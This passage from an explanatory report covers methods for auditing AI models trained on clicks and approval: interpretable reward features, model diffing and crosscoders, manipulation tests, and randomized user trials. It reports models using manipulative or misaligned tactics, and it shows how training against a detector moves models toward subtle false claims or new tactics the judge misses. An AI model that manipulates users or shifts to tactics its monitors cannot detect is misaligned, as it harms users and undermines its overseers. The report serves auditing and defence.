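Across seven datasets, the readable features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that people cannot interpret. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the remaining third could include a tactic they miss. In one dataset, annotators explained in writing why they preferred a reply. Their reasons matched at least one feature active in that comparison 60.4% of the time, but randomly chosen inactive features also matched 33.3% of the time.

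The features only show correlations. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to what people had asked. The method is also poor at detecting lies, because the lists of numbers it starts from are unlikely to record whether a statement is correct. At the online shop, it might show that mentions of limited stock win clicks, but someone would still have to check whether the stock was really limited.

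*Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, notes that testing whether a suggested headline feature correlates with engagement is easy. But an overall correlation can miss a tactic that works on only one group. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables that researchers choose. With that change, a company could look for features that predict approval among users who seem dependent on its chatbot, even if other users dislike those features.

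### Comparing two models without a list

Auditors can also search for differences between the models' outputs. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. The language model then turned each group into a claim, for example, that one model gives more dangerous advice.

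They tested each claim on 500 new prompts. A claim's *frequency* is the share of prompts where a judge finds more of the behaviour in one model's reply than in the other's. Its *accuracy* is how often, in those cases, the reply with more of the behaviour comes from the model the claim names. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the claim about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. A method based on a sparse autoencoder also found the harmful advice, but its claims tended to be more literal. For another model, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the language model reported more tables.

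Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, reporting only side effects such as shorter replies. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and the model never stated it. A tactic aimed at dependent users could go undetected in the same way if the prompts contained no sign of dependence. Kempf and colleagues also note that their measures assess only the differences a method reports, so they can't show how many it missed.

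These comparisons need only the models' outputs, so outsiders can apply them to commercial chatbots. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a 46.3-point gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5 in the share of replies that offered further help, often as a closing line. Such offers could keep a conversation going, but the two companies' models differ in too many ways for the gap to show what either learned from engagement.

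A developer with access to both models' internals can look for changes that have not yet shown up in any output. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from the internal activity of two models. The standard version tends to miss small changes, because it does better by representing what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve most of the features for differences and add a penalty,

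‖Δ − (W₁ − W₀)z‖².

Here Δ is the trained model's activity minus the baseline's, z records which of the reserved features are active, and W₁ and W₀ convert those features back into the activity of the trained model and the baseline. The penalty is small only if the reserved features account for Δ.

They tested the method on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with a known hidden change, such as a false belief or a secret word. For each model, they examined the three features most specific to the trained version. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the relevant behaviour, which is better evidence than a correlation. They also strengthened them in the baseline model to test whether it already had the capability. The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as methods that don't use them.

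None of the ten models was trained on clicks or likes, so it is uncertain how well the method would find a sales tactic. The features can also be hard to interpret. In one model, a single feature responded to sexual language, role-play, manipulative persuasion and risky investments. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models with different internal designs, calls the approach a first step that needs rigorous validation by other methods.

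### Manipulation tests from 2026

Several manipulation tests published in 2026 could provide ready-made inputs for a comparison with the baseline. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and how much it influenced the people it talked to. Wei and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business created by Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies when negotiating prices with suppliers.

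To measure the effect of engagement training, a laboratory would have to run the same test on the saved baseline and include a condition in which the model is given no hidden goal or instruction to persuade.

The choice of test also matters. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found almost no relationship between models' rankings on different tasks, so a good score on a debate test gives little assurance about how a model will behave in sales. Standard tests also missed harm aimed at particular users in simulations by Williams and colleagues. A company that sells a companion app would learn more from testing how its model responds when lonely users try to say goodbye.

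### Testing effects on real users

A company can randomly assign some users to the baseline model instead of the optimised one and follow both groups for months. It should assign them when they join, because earlier exposure to the optimised model can have lasting effects, as exposure to X's algorithmic feed did.

Delayed outcomes, such as refunds, can reveal problems that clicks don't, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose the online shop sends 10,000 visitors to each version. With the baseline, 200 people buy and 10 return the product. With the optimised model, 240 buy and 14 return it, so the refund rate rises from 5.0% to 5.8%. The new advertisements may have misled people, or they may have been honest but attracted customers who were less sure what they wanted. The shop should compare results for all visitors, including those who bought nothing, and ask people who return a product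 whether it matched the advertisement.

Such tests can also require very large samples. Detecting a rise in the refund rate from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,000 buyers in each group. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, that means about 1.6 million clicks per group.

Researchers could ask a chatbot's users a week later whether they regret following its advice, and after a few months how they are doing. They also need to contact people who have stopped using the chatbot, since those it harmed may be more likely to leave. Detecting an average change in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group. If the chatbot lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation but only for 2% of users, the average change is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 157,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the affected users in advance, 63 per group would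 be enough.

A randomised test of two models shows which one leaves people better off, but not which tactic made the difference. A company could test a suspected tactic by removing it from a random half of the optimised model's replies. If the edited replies earn fewer clicks and lead to fewer complaints, the tactic probably increased clicks but left customers worse off.

Simulated users can't replace these tests. Persson and colleagues show that simulated responses can recover an effect on people if two conditions hold. First, the simulated response, together with what is known about each user, must capture everything about the change that affects the human outcome. Second, the relationship between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new test as in the data used to learn it. In their analysis of Upworthy's tests, correcting the simulated responses with human data closed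 the gap with the real effect. But a company can't fully verify these conditions for something new, such as a tactic a model has just learned, without asking people. The problem is harder for long-term outcomes such as regret.

Outsiders usually can't run these experiments, so independent audits depend on access to a company's logs. The logs would need to show which model version wrote each reply, what hidden instructions and user information it was given, how the user reacted and which experimental group the user was in. Without the version and the group, an auditor could count tactics but not attribute them to training. To protect privacy, auditors could run their own judge on the company's computers and take away only the counts.

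### When the detector becomes part of training

A company with a judge that can detect a tactic may want to penalise that tactic in training. Penalties reduced misaligned tactics in the courtroom experiment, but a judge used to set the penalty can no longer measure success independently, because training also rewards whatever the judge fails to detect.

Suppose 2% of the baseline's advertisements contain an obvious false claim, another 2% contain a subtle one that the judge always misses, and none contain both. Each kind of claim gives a scoring advantage of 4β. In theory, training without a penalty raises each share to about 35%. If a penalty cancels the advantage of the obvious claims, their share falls to about 1%, but the share with subtle claims rises to 53%. The total share with false claims falls only from 69% to 54%, even though the judge now finds them in about 1% of advertisements.

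When Williams and colleagues filtered the training data of their booking chatbot, it made a similar shift, from falsely confirming bookings to discouraging them. To catch such a change, a company should keep a second judge and a sample of human labels out of training. It should also repeat the open-ended search for differences, because the new tactic may not be on its list of tactics.

Developers can also correct the signal before training. Movva and colleagues took comparisons from LMArena in which voters had preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal, and reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 clearest cases. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. One trained on the corrected choices picked it in 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tasks. The same approach could remove rewards for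 flattery or false urgency, but only if someone can recognise which choices to reverse. For false urgency, that again requires checking the facts.
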